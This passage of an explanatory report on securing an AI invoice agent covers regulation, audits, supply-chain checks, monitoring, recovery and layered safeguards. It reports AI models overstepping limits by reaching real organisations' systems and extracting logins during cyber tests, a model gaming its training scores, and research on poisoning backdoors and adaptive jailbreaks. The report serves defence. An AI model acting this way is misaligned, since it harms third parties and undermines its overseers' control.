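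| NCSC advice | Rule for the invoice agent | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set red lines, and say when the agent must seek approval | It never edits account numbers, and proposes any new one to a clerk | An attempted edit with the agent's login fails |
| Deny network access by default | It can reach the mail server, the payment software and the model's vendor | The network settings, and a test connection that fails |
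| Give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials | It has its own login, and its keys expire daily | A list of its accounts and keys, with dates |
| Name who is responsible | The head of accounts by day, the duty IT manager at night | Both people know it |
| Protect the logs | Neither the agent nor the clerks can edit them | An attempted deletion fails |
| Be able to halt the agent immediately | Anyone in accounts or IT can cut its connections | A timed drill |

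The last row mentions connections because, as Turner reports, stopping the agent's own program may not be enough. The NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and its link to the model. It suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are around to notice problems, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

The wholesaler currently checks for theft by comparing supplier statements each month, which would not satisfy the agency. In a separate statement about recent incidents, the NCSC's technology chief Ollie Whitehouse said that detection after the fact "will not be enough". The advice doesn't include any estimate of how much protection each measure gives, so the wholesaler can't use it to decide which measure to pay for first.

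### Law, standards and voluntary advice

A vendor that claims to be "compliant" may be referring to a law, a standard or advice, and not all of these are binding. A law applies whether or not the organisation agrees to it. A standard binds only those who have promised to follow it, usually in a contract, unless a law makes it compulsory. Advice is not binding, though ignoring it may look bad after an incident.

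| Document | Status | Who it concerns | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | Those within its definitions | Annual audits from 2028 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Standard | Developers, operators and those who control data | Published December 2025 |
| NIST control overlays and Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary for private companies | Any organisation using AI | In development since 2025 |
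| NCSC interim advice | Advice | Organisations running autonomous agents | August 2026, until formal guidance replaces it |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but hidden text in a document is fairly clearly an input designed to make a model err.

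These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin adds that not every system in a listed area is high-risk.

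Punzi and colleagues note that the Act's high-risk list includes systems that rank job applicants. It doesn't include systems that pay suppliers, so Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the wholesaler's agent. An organisation that alters a system it bought should check its duties again, because ETSI points out that operators who make changes can count as providers under the Act.

Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028. The wholesaler only uses an agent that another company built, so it should check whether the law's definitions cover it before budgeting for an auditor.

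ETSI's standard has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. "Shall" marks what an organisation must do to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. For example, organisations shall test a system before deploying it and should use independent testers, so a vendor can claim conformity without independent testing. The wholesaler would fail the requirement to test before deployment because its only security test is the one its vendor ran before launch.

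National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, but adoption doesn't make it law. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. A company that follows the standard therefore can't assume it has met Article 15. The standard also has voluntary origins. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to guidelines by the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA, and to a UK government code of practice.

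NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against AI-assisted attacks. NIST's control overlays are more detailed, selecting and adapting measures from its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls for particular uses of AI. The 2025 concept paper for the overlays proposed one for single agents and another for groups of agents. The SP 800-53 catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies but not for private companies.

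TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, expects the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience bill to include AI protections, particularly on reporting incidents.

### Auditing a policy

An assessor can pick one rule and trace it to the control that enforces it. For the rule on bank details, the assessor would ask the head of accounts whether she knows she owns the rule, find the setting that puts a change on hold, try to bypass that setting with the agent's login, and read the record of the attempt. The assessor will often find that nothing enforces the rule, for example because the policy refers to a procedure that relies on a setting nobody switched on.

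An assessor who starts with the year's bank account changes and checks for the phone call behind each one can find ways of changing an account that the rule's author never considered, such as a bulk upload when the company moved to new software.

If eight of 100 changes skipped the call, a random sample of 30 would miss all eight about 5% of the time. With so few changes, it is better to have a program compare every one with the call records and to spend the assessor's time on the exceptions. The assessor should ask for every case in which someone overrode the rule, then check who approved it, why, and whether the exception has ended. The assessor should look more closely at days when the approver was on holiday, the end of the financial year, and the demands of the largest supplier. An empty list of exceptions may mean that everyone complied, or that people break the rule without telling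 anyone.

Interviews help to explain what the records show. It is more useful to ask the clerk to describe the last change she handled, or what she does when the supplier doesn't answer the phone and the payment run closes in an hour, than to ask whether she follows the rule, because she will say yes to that. She may reveal that her manager also measures how many invoices she pays on time, which conflicts with the rule every Friday. The assessor should interview her without her manager present and keep her name out of the report where possible.

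The assessor can also ask who is allowed to stop the agent, putting the question separately to the clerk, her manager and someone in IT. If they give three different answers, the wholesaler hasn't settled the matter, regardless of what is written in its policy.

### Whether compliance improves security

Supporters of binding rules argue that without them, organisations put off security work. Punzi and colleagues, citing earlier legal work, say that voluntary principles have had limited practical effect because each organisation decides how to apply them. Rules also give buyers more leverage. The wholesaler is too small to demand test results from its vendor, but it could get them if many customers insisted on the same standard.

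Critics reply that organisations end up working to satisfy the auditor, and that the rules lag behind the attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for the challenges agents pose. Its members have an interest in the question because they would have to obey stricter rules, but much of the attack path in the invoice case does fall outside older frameworks.

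Neither side has much measured evidence about AI. Nobody seems to have compared attack success rates at organisations that follow ETSI's standard with rates at similar organisations that don't, and the standard is too new for a good comparison. Even a favourable result would be hard to interpret, since careful organisations are likely to adopt the standard first.

The nearest evidence concerns single requirements. ETSI obliges organisations to include AI in their security training, yet Ho and colleagues found no significant link between recent annual training and clicks on phishing emails. Although this result covers only one kind of course and one kind of attack, it shows that an organisation can fully meet a training requirement and get very little benefit from it.

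Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider whose system lets through one attack in a hundred and one whose system lets through one in five could both claim to comply. A requirement to remove a permission is less open to dispute. The wholesaler could train its staff, publish a disclosure policy and keep a complete inventory, all of which ETSI requires, and still pay the fraudster because the agent's login can edit bank accounts. That login would also break ETSI's rule on permissions, but an auditor who read only the documents would not find out.

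## Process: supply chain, changes, monitoring and recovery

The vendor of the wholesaler's invoice agent tested it once, before launch. Since then, the vendor may have replaced the model, someone in IT may have reworded the agent's instructions, and the open-source library that extracts text from PDFs has probably had several updates. Any of these changes could have weakened a control that worked during that test. Process controls are routines for catching and fixing such problems, from checking components before use to repairing the system after an attack.

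### Checking data, models and software on arrival

Few organisations build every part of an AI system themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries in October 2025, and updated it in March 2026. The Centre recommends starting with an inventory. An AI bill of materials lists a model's training data sources and known limitations, and a software bill of materials lists the programs and libraries around it. Without the software list, the wholesaler couldn't easily tell whether a newly reported flaw in a PDF library affects its agent.

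Staff should quarantine outside data on an isolated machine, run automated scans for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and move the data to internal systems only after it passes. Model files need the same treatment, because some formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Formats that hold only the model's numbers avoid this risk, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre says they rarely have significant downsides. It also cites 2025 research which found that malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms and that the platforms' security checks did not flag them.

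A publisher can post a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, so that recipients can check whether the file changed on the way. The recipient recalculates the hash and compares it with the posted one. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. But an attacker who can replace the file on the publisher's website can probably replace the hash too, so publishers also sign files with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

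A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. If someone poisoned the training data, the publisher will sign the poisoned model and every customer's check will succeed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre makes the same point about data. It says that records that would show every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of the data they used and where it came from, and to use filters that detect poisoned content.

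The wholesaler can check the hash and signature of its PDF library, but the model runs on the vendor's computers, so the wholesaler has no model file to check. It has to ask the vendor which version is running and what the vendor verified. It can at least keep a registry of approved versions, with one line for each tested combination of model, instructions and library. If the vendor can't say which version answered on a given day, the registry is of little use, and the assessor should report that as a gap.

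### Why a few hundred poisoned documents matter

Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even that share is an enormous amount of text, so developers could once hope that a model's size protected it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the source of the 250-document figure that Banerjee and Aarne cite. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured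 the backdoor's effect by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger, on a scale where an increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at all four model sizes, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. No attack succeeded with 100 documents. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of that data would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

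Spot checks are unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 100,000 of them at random would have roughly a 15% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning is closer to what a company like the wholesaler might do. If the vendor offered to fine-tune the agent on five years of invoices, a dishonest supplier who had sent one every week would have written about 260 of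 them. Souly and colleagues didn't test anything like invoices, but their results suggest that it would be unwise to rely on honest suppliers' invoices to dilute hers.

A backdoor that makes an agent take a particular harmful action might need more examples than one that makes a model produce gibberish. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they didn't have to get their documents past a developer's filters. Their result is a good reason to check where data comes from, but it doesn't show that anyone can easily poison a commercial model.

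### Changes that void an earlier test

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and data. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the same injections often fooled an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini but almost never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. A vendor that switched from Haiku to GPT-4o-mini to save money would make the agent much easier to attack, and the wholesaler might not notice because invoices would still come through.

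Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, so it helps to work out what each kind of change could have affected.

| Change to the invoice agent | What the old results no longer cover | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | How often it obeys hidden text, and how often it mishandles honest invoices | All attack tests and a full set of harmless invoices, several times each |
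| New wording in its instructions | Its behaviour on the tasks concerned, and any rule that exists only in the instructions | Attacks on those tasks, and a sample of the others |
| New tool or permission | The list of attack paths, and the worst result if an attack fools the agent | The system diagram, attempts with the agent's login, and attacks aimed at the new tool |
| New data source | The points where outside text enters, and whether the system labels that text correctly | Injections through the new source, and a check of the labels |
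| New PDF library | Which text in a file reaches the model | Hash and signature checks, and files with hidden text |

The repeat tests also have to be large enough to catch occasional failures. If a new version follows 5% of injections and the attempts are independent, a test of 20 injections will miss the problem about 36% of the time, and a test of 100 will miss it less than 1% of the time.

For each change, the wholesaler could have a second person read the proposal, then test the change on a copy of the system that cannot make payments. The updated agent might handle only 20 of the 400 suppliers for the first week. IT should keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails. Urgent fixes can go live before review as long as somebody reviews them the next day, because a hurried fix is one of the likelier ways to grant a permission by accident.

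Review breaks down when changes arrive faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company's staff were producing tasks for training its models faster than they could vet them, so in April they froze all changes for about a month. They rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults, including broken tasks and ones a model could cheat on. Each repaired task needed a new certificate before anyone could use it in training again. The process still wasn't perfect, since reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. The same kind of backlog would make a tampered task more likely to pass review, although no attacker was involved in this case.

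Some changes happen outside the organisation. An address that was harmless when the wholesaler put it on the agent's approved list could have a new owner a year later. An assessor should therefore ask when someone last rechecked the list, even if the change log is empty.

### Monitoring in use

Testing can't cover every invoice the agent will receive, so somebody has to monitor it in use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends monitoring both inputs and outputs. Unusual inputs may indicate evasion or prompt injection, and unusual outputs may indicate a backdoor. The Centre also warns that comparing live results with a reference set is pointless if an attacker has tampered with the reference set too.

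For the invoice agent, a useful log entry would record the invoice's hash, the versions in use, every tool call, and the clerk's decision on any proposed bank account. Software could then alert the head of accounts if:

- two suppliers suddenly share a bank account
- the agent proposes more new accounts in a day than it usually does in a month
- the agent tries to use a tool or reach an address that isn't on its list
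- an account changes without a record of a phone call

These alerts use simple rules to flag events that are rare in legitimate business, so they should produce few false alarms. Monitoring is harder when normal activity looks like an attack. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of real incidents and 1% of harmless runs, and one run in 10,000 is a real incident. Staff would investigate about 110 false alarms for every incident the monitor caught, and probably start closing alerts unread.

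Attackers also look for gaps in monitoring. FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Incident Detection and Response Program* (2026) is an August audit of ordinary IT at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits. It recommends that the agency assess how it maintains its detection strategies, to find where coverage is missing. The wholesaler's assessor could do the same by asking, for each step of the attack path from the scoping stage, which alert would go off and who would receive it.

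### The misconfigured evaluations of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure of process in which its models reached the systems of three real organisations during security tests that were supposed to be simulations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). No outside attacker was involved. The models were looking for a piece of data hidden on the networks of fictional companies. Irregular, which builds such tests for AI developers, had set up the test environments.

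Several procedures failed. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Anthropic believed internet access was off when it was on, and neither company checked before the runs began. The instructions to the models stated that there was no internet access but did not limit where the models could search. In one test, the fictional company's name matched a real website's domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that Irregular's staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the site was not widely known. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

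Monitoring didn't make up for the missing checks. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it usually ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run. Irregular also said that existing monitoring tools flagged the attacks the models were supposed to carry out as well.

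The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified all three incidents the next day, after reviewing 141,006 runs, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection is fair, since Anthropic began its review only after another company's disclosure.

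The first search also missed some records. In August, while preparing material for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. An organisation that has just discovered an incident should be careful about announcing how many incidents occurred.

A mistake by one supplier, Irregular, affected several customers. OpenAI reported that its models had also been able to reach the internet because of a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, names Meta as a third company affected. Each developer had a contract with a specialist, but none seems to have tested in advance whether the specialist's environment was cut off from the internet.

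The new procedures address these failures fairly directly:

| What failed | What Anthropic or Irregular changed |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody checked that the internet was off | Anthropic requires a check of the configuration before every evaluation |
| Instructions set no limits | Every prompt must list permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as orders rather than descriptions |
| A fictional name matched a real domain | Irregular plans to recheck names before each run, because people register new domains all the time |
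| Reviews came afterwards and covered a sample | A monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
| The two companies understood the setup differently | Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers |

When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old records, those that block actions live reliably caught the incidents. Another type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed one incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. The wholesaler should therefore base its alerts on the payment software's log and give little weight to the agent's own explanation. Anthropic's results are encouraging, but the company already knew what the incidents looked like when it built these monitors. It also concluded in September that the models' behaviour had been partly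 at fault, so closing the procedural gaps may not be enough.

### Stopping an attack and continuing by hand

Once someone at the wholesaler suspects an attack, the first job is to limit the damage. IT cuts the agent's connections, and accounts holds payments to any payee whose bank details changed recently. The hold is needed because stopping the agent doesn't reverse a change it has already made, and the payment software would still pay the fraudster on Friday.

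Staff must also cancel the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to reach other services, because a thief who has copied a key can still use it after the agent is switched off. In March 2026 attackers stole such a key from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and used up a substantial amount of its credit for running AI models. METR (2026) believes that the thieves got no sensitive information. IT should find out before an emergency which other programs use each key. Otherwise, someone may hesitate to cancel a key for fear of stopping a system such as payroll. People's access needs cancelling too, and FDIC OIG recommends timetables based on risk for removing the access of dismissed employees.

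The business still has to pay its suppliers while the agent is off. In fallback operation, people or simpler software do the essential part of the work. If the wholesaler gets 400 invoices a week and a clerk needs six minutes for each, processing them by hand takes 40 hours, about one full-time job. The wholesaler should decide in advance who will do this work and which invoices can wait. The clerks also need to remember how to process invoices, and they may not after leaving it to the agent for two years. The phone-call rule must still apply, because a fraudster could cause the outage and then send new bank details to a clerk who is working late to catch up.

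### Rolling back and retraining

To undo a harmful change, IT can roll back to an earlier version of the model, the instructions or the settings. This works only if the wholesaler or its vendor has kept that version and knows when the problem started. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back a model that had begun to game its scoring during training. It discarded three days of training, resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

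The wholesaler's data is harder to roll back than its software. Restoring last month's payment records would remove the fraudster's account, but it would also undo every genuine change since then, so suppliers who had changed banks would be paid at their old ones. Staff have to check each change against the call records and delete any notes the agent saved from the hostile invoice. Rolling back the software may also bring back a weakness that the newer version fixed.

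Retraining is the last resort if poisoning has affected every saved copy of the model. The developer has to find and remove the bad data, train again from a clean starting point and repeat the tests. Training the poisoned model further on clean data is less reliable, since in Souly and colleagues' experiment this weakened the backdoor only gradually. The wholesaler can't retrain its vendor's model, so it would have to switch to another one or keep working by hand.

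The longer an attack goes unnoticed, the more there is to repair. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a developer discovering only after nine months that its programming agent was poisoned. By then, every piece of software the agent helped to write is suspect. A compromised invoice agent would cause a similar problem on a smaller scale, because staff would have to check each payment record it had touched since the attack began.

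### Timing a rehearsal

Three measurements show how well an organisation handles an attack. Time to detect runs from the attacker's first successful action until a person notices something is wrong or a monitor raises an alert. Time to contain runs from detection until the attacker can do no further harm. Time to restore runs from containment until the system is back in normal service with correct records. Organisations measure these times from different starting points, so an assessor should state the starting point for each figure before comparing figures.

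The April incident at Anthropic took about three months to detect. Stopping the tests took less than a day, but the models had also extracted login details from one organisation. Those details presumably remained usable until the organisation learned of the problem and changed them, so for that organisation containment took at least four days more.

The wholesaler can measure its own times with a rehearsal. The assessor sets up a dummy supplier whose payments cannot leave the company, and an administrator changes its bank account as if the fraudster had got past the clerk. The head of accounts knows about the exercise and can stop it, but the staff who should notice the change do not. Suppose the wholesaler has started reading its list of account changes every Wednesday afternoon, and the rehearsal goes like this:

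| When | What happens | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 09:00 | The administrator changes the dummy supplier's account | The clock starts |
| Wednesday 15:00 | A clerk notices a change without a phone call | Time to detect: 54 hours |
| Wednesday 16:30 | IT has cut off the agent and cancelled its keys, and accounts has put the payment on hold | Time to contain: 1.5 hours |
| Friday 10:30 | Staff have corrected the record, tested the agent and restarted it | Time to restore: 42 hours |

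A real fraudster would have had 55.5 hours. If the payment run starts at 14:00 on Friday, the wholesaler would have kept its money with almost two days to spare. It would also have met its limit of two working days without payments, even without processing any invoices by hand.

But that result depends on the day of the change. If the administrator had made it on Thursday morning, nobody would have read the list until the following Wednesday, five days after the money had gone. Faster work by IT wouldn't have helped, because containment accounts for only 1.5 of the 55.5 hours. Reading the list on Friday morning, shortly before the run, would help a great deal and cost nothing. The five-day wait for new accounts, described earlier as a hard limit, would also help, because a Wednesday reading would then always come before the money left.

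The assessor should therefore repeat the rehearsal on different days, including one when the clerk who usually reads the list is on holiday. The assessor should also have the staff actually carry out the recovery steps on a copy of the system. They may find that the vendor deleted the previous model version months ago, or that only the absent clerk can cancel the agent's keys.

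## How much protection several layers give together

Suppose the wholesaler's injection filter misses 10% of hostile invoices, and the clerk who confirms new bank accounts approves 20% of fraudulent ones. The usual way to combine these rates is to multiply them, which gives the wholesaler an estimate that 2% of attacks succeed. A third layer with a 10% miss rate would lower the estimate to 0.2%.

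*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. The individual failure rates are the same in both situations, so an assessor who has only those rates can't tell which one applies to the organisation.

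Independence means that the clerk has the same 20% chance of approving a fraud whether or not the filter has missed it. That is doubtful, because an invoice that gets past the filter because its payment details look ordinary will probably look ordinary to the clerk too.

### A formula for two layers

If two layers face the same attacks, the probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

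Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. To calculate ρ from a test, the assessor makes a column for each layer, with a 1 for every attack it missed and a 0 for every attack it stopped, then calculates the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two columns. If ρ is 0, the second term is zero and multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer. A positive ρ means that the layers tend to miss the same attacks, and a negative ρ means that each tends to catch what the other misses.

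For the filter and the clerk, the square root is 0.12. If ρ is 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.036 = 5.6%, almost three times the wholesaler's estimate. The clerk still approves 20% of all frauds, but 56% of those the filter missed.

When two layers have different miss rates, ρ cannot reach 1. The maximum for this pair is 0.67, where the clerk misses everything the filter misses and the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as the filter's alone. A ρ of 0.3 therefore means more overlap for some pairs of layers than for others. At that value, adding the clerk still cuts the miss rate substantially, from 10% to 5.6%.

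The formula has two other limits. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that it applies to two layers examining the same input, whereas real layers usually run in sequence and one may change what the next receives. With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the layers miss an attack, so assessors have to measure that rate directly.

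### Why separately built layers fail together

Many people picture defence in depth using the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The model is useful, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Software engineers faced that question in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams each write a version of the same program. Yang (2026) recounts in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that Knight and Leveson tested such versions in 1986 and found that they don't fail independently. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown that two versions can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams have nothing in common.

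Multiplying the miss rates of two layers can greatly underestimate how many attacks get past both. Suppose 21% of attacks are hard, and each layer misses half of the hard ones at random and none of the others. Each layer then misses 10.5% of all attacks. Both miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 5.25% of the total, but multiplying their miss rates gives only 1.1%.

Littlewood and Strigini applied this work to security in 2004, treating the adversary as the common cause of failure. The older theory assumes that inputs arrive in a fixed mixture of easy and hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the analogy with ordinary reliability fails because an attacker chooses the inputs. For example, a fraudster who discovers which invoices are hard will stop sending easy ones.

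### Yang's test of rules and judges

Yang tested five layers that check an agent's actions before they take effect. One was a set of 174 rules, each matching a pattern in the text of the action. The other four were "judges", language models that read the action and classified it as allow, warn, block or review (refer to a person). Of the 1,119 labelled actions in the test, 560 were ones that a layer should block, such as those that destroyed data or exposed passwords.

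The table gives the results for two pairs, counting a referral as a catch.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two judges (Claude Haiku and Claude Opus) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |
| The rules and one judge (Claude Opus) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | About 0 |

The rules are less accurate than the second judge, but pairing them with the first judge lets through a quarter as many attacks as pairing the two judges. Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges but in none of the four pairs that combined rules with a judge. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek model added later missed many of the same attacks as the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

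These results don't prove that rules and judges are independent. Seven joint misses are compatible with a true joint-miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang set a margin for independence in advance, found that the data could not establish independence within it, and claims only to have detected no correlation. On another team's collection of 558 risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, pairs of layers that included rules were about midway between independence and complete overlap.

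The rules also had an advantage on much of the test, because they come from Yang's own project, which tuned them on 300 of the actions and added rules after seeing failures among another 630. On the 189 actions from an area the rules weren't written for, they missed 46 of the 87 that should have been blocked. Even if a layer fails independently of the others, it can at best halve the number of attacks that get through if it misses half of them.

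The vendor used an older version of the model to answer 50 of the 112 batches meant for one of the judges, Claude Opus 5. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded the model for each call. That field made it possible to check the two versions separately, and the misses of both had almost no correlation with those of the rules.

### Equivalent independent layers

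Yang also converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(P(both miss)) / ln(g)

For two layers, g is √(p₁p₂), the geometric mean of their miss rates, and n is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would let through as many attacks as the real pair does. For the two judges in the table, n = ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second judge adds about as much protection as a third of an independent layer. For the rules and one judge, n is 2.06. For all four judges together, n is at most 1.8.

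A value of n above 1 doesn't always mean that the second layer helps. Suppose one filter misses 1% of attacks and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The second filter adds nothing, but g is 0.071 and n is 1.74. This is the pair's floor, the value of n when one layer's misses fall entirely within the other's. The floor is ln(the smaller miss rate)/ln(g), which equals 1 only if the two miss rates are the same. For the 87 unfamiliar attacks, the pairs of rules and judge scored between 1.75 and 2.05 when referrals counted as misses, but their floors were 1.54 to 1.73, so combining the layers helped less than the scores alone would indicate.

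The measure also doesn't account for how effective each layer is. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of attacks score a perfect 2, but together they let through 81% of attacks.

A buyer deciding whether to add a layer can count the attacks it would catch that the existing layers miss. Yang did this for every combination of three judges, counting referrals as misses. Adding the rules caught between 17 and 28 more attacks, and adding the fourth judge caught between 0 and 13. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as a 20% improvement, but it caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

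### How to count a referral to a person

One of the judges, an OpenAI model, answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. The other layers did so for between 2 and 17. Whether a referral counts as a catch or a miss therefore changes that judge's results far more than the others':

| What Yang measured | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
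| The judge's own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the four | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25, the lowest | At least 0.33, like the rest |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Attacks it adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with another company's judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

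Yang describes all five as reversed conclusions, but the last two are reductions. In all five, counting referrals as catches makes the judge that refers most look better than it is. The comparison in the third row also depends on the test set. On the unfamiliar actions, rules plus a judge clearly won at most one comparison in 12.

How to count a referral depends on what happens to it. If nobody reads it and the action goes ahead, it counts as a miss. At the wholesaler it would go to the clerk, who approves a fifth of frauds, so it counts as about 0.8 of a catch at most. An assessor comparing products should ask for the number of referrals as well as the miss rate, because a vendor can lower the miss rate by making its product refer more cases to the customer's staff.

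### When the attacker adapts

Nobody in Yang's test was trying to evade the layers. An attacker who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The rules and judge together would then miss as much as the judge does alone, 10.5% instead of 1.3%, and the attacker could also adapt to the judge.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b. The safeguards were a guard classifier, two filters based on statistics of the text, two probes that read the model's internal numbers, an instruction priming the model to refuse, and a vote over slightly altered copies of the prompt. An attacking program was given the identity of the safeguard it faced and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. It succeeded in 74% of attempts against Vicuna with no safeguard.

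They distinguish three questions that people often treat as one:

| Question | What stays the same | Finding on Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can an attacker who adapts to each safeguard get the same requests past both? | The harmful request | Largely yes, but repeated attacks on the unprotected model agree just as much |
| Do two safeguards miss the same prompt? | The exact prompt | Four of the seven let nearly every prompt through, so they miss the same ones |
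| What gets through the assembled system? | Nothing, since the attacker targets the whole system | More than the separate tests suggest |

Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Excluding the guard classifier, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair stood out from the 0.62 level, so these correlations don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses.

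For the second question, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. One filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything. An assessor who tested only the safeguards could mistake this for a shared blind spot, so it is worth running the same prompts on the unprotected system too.

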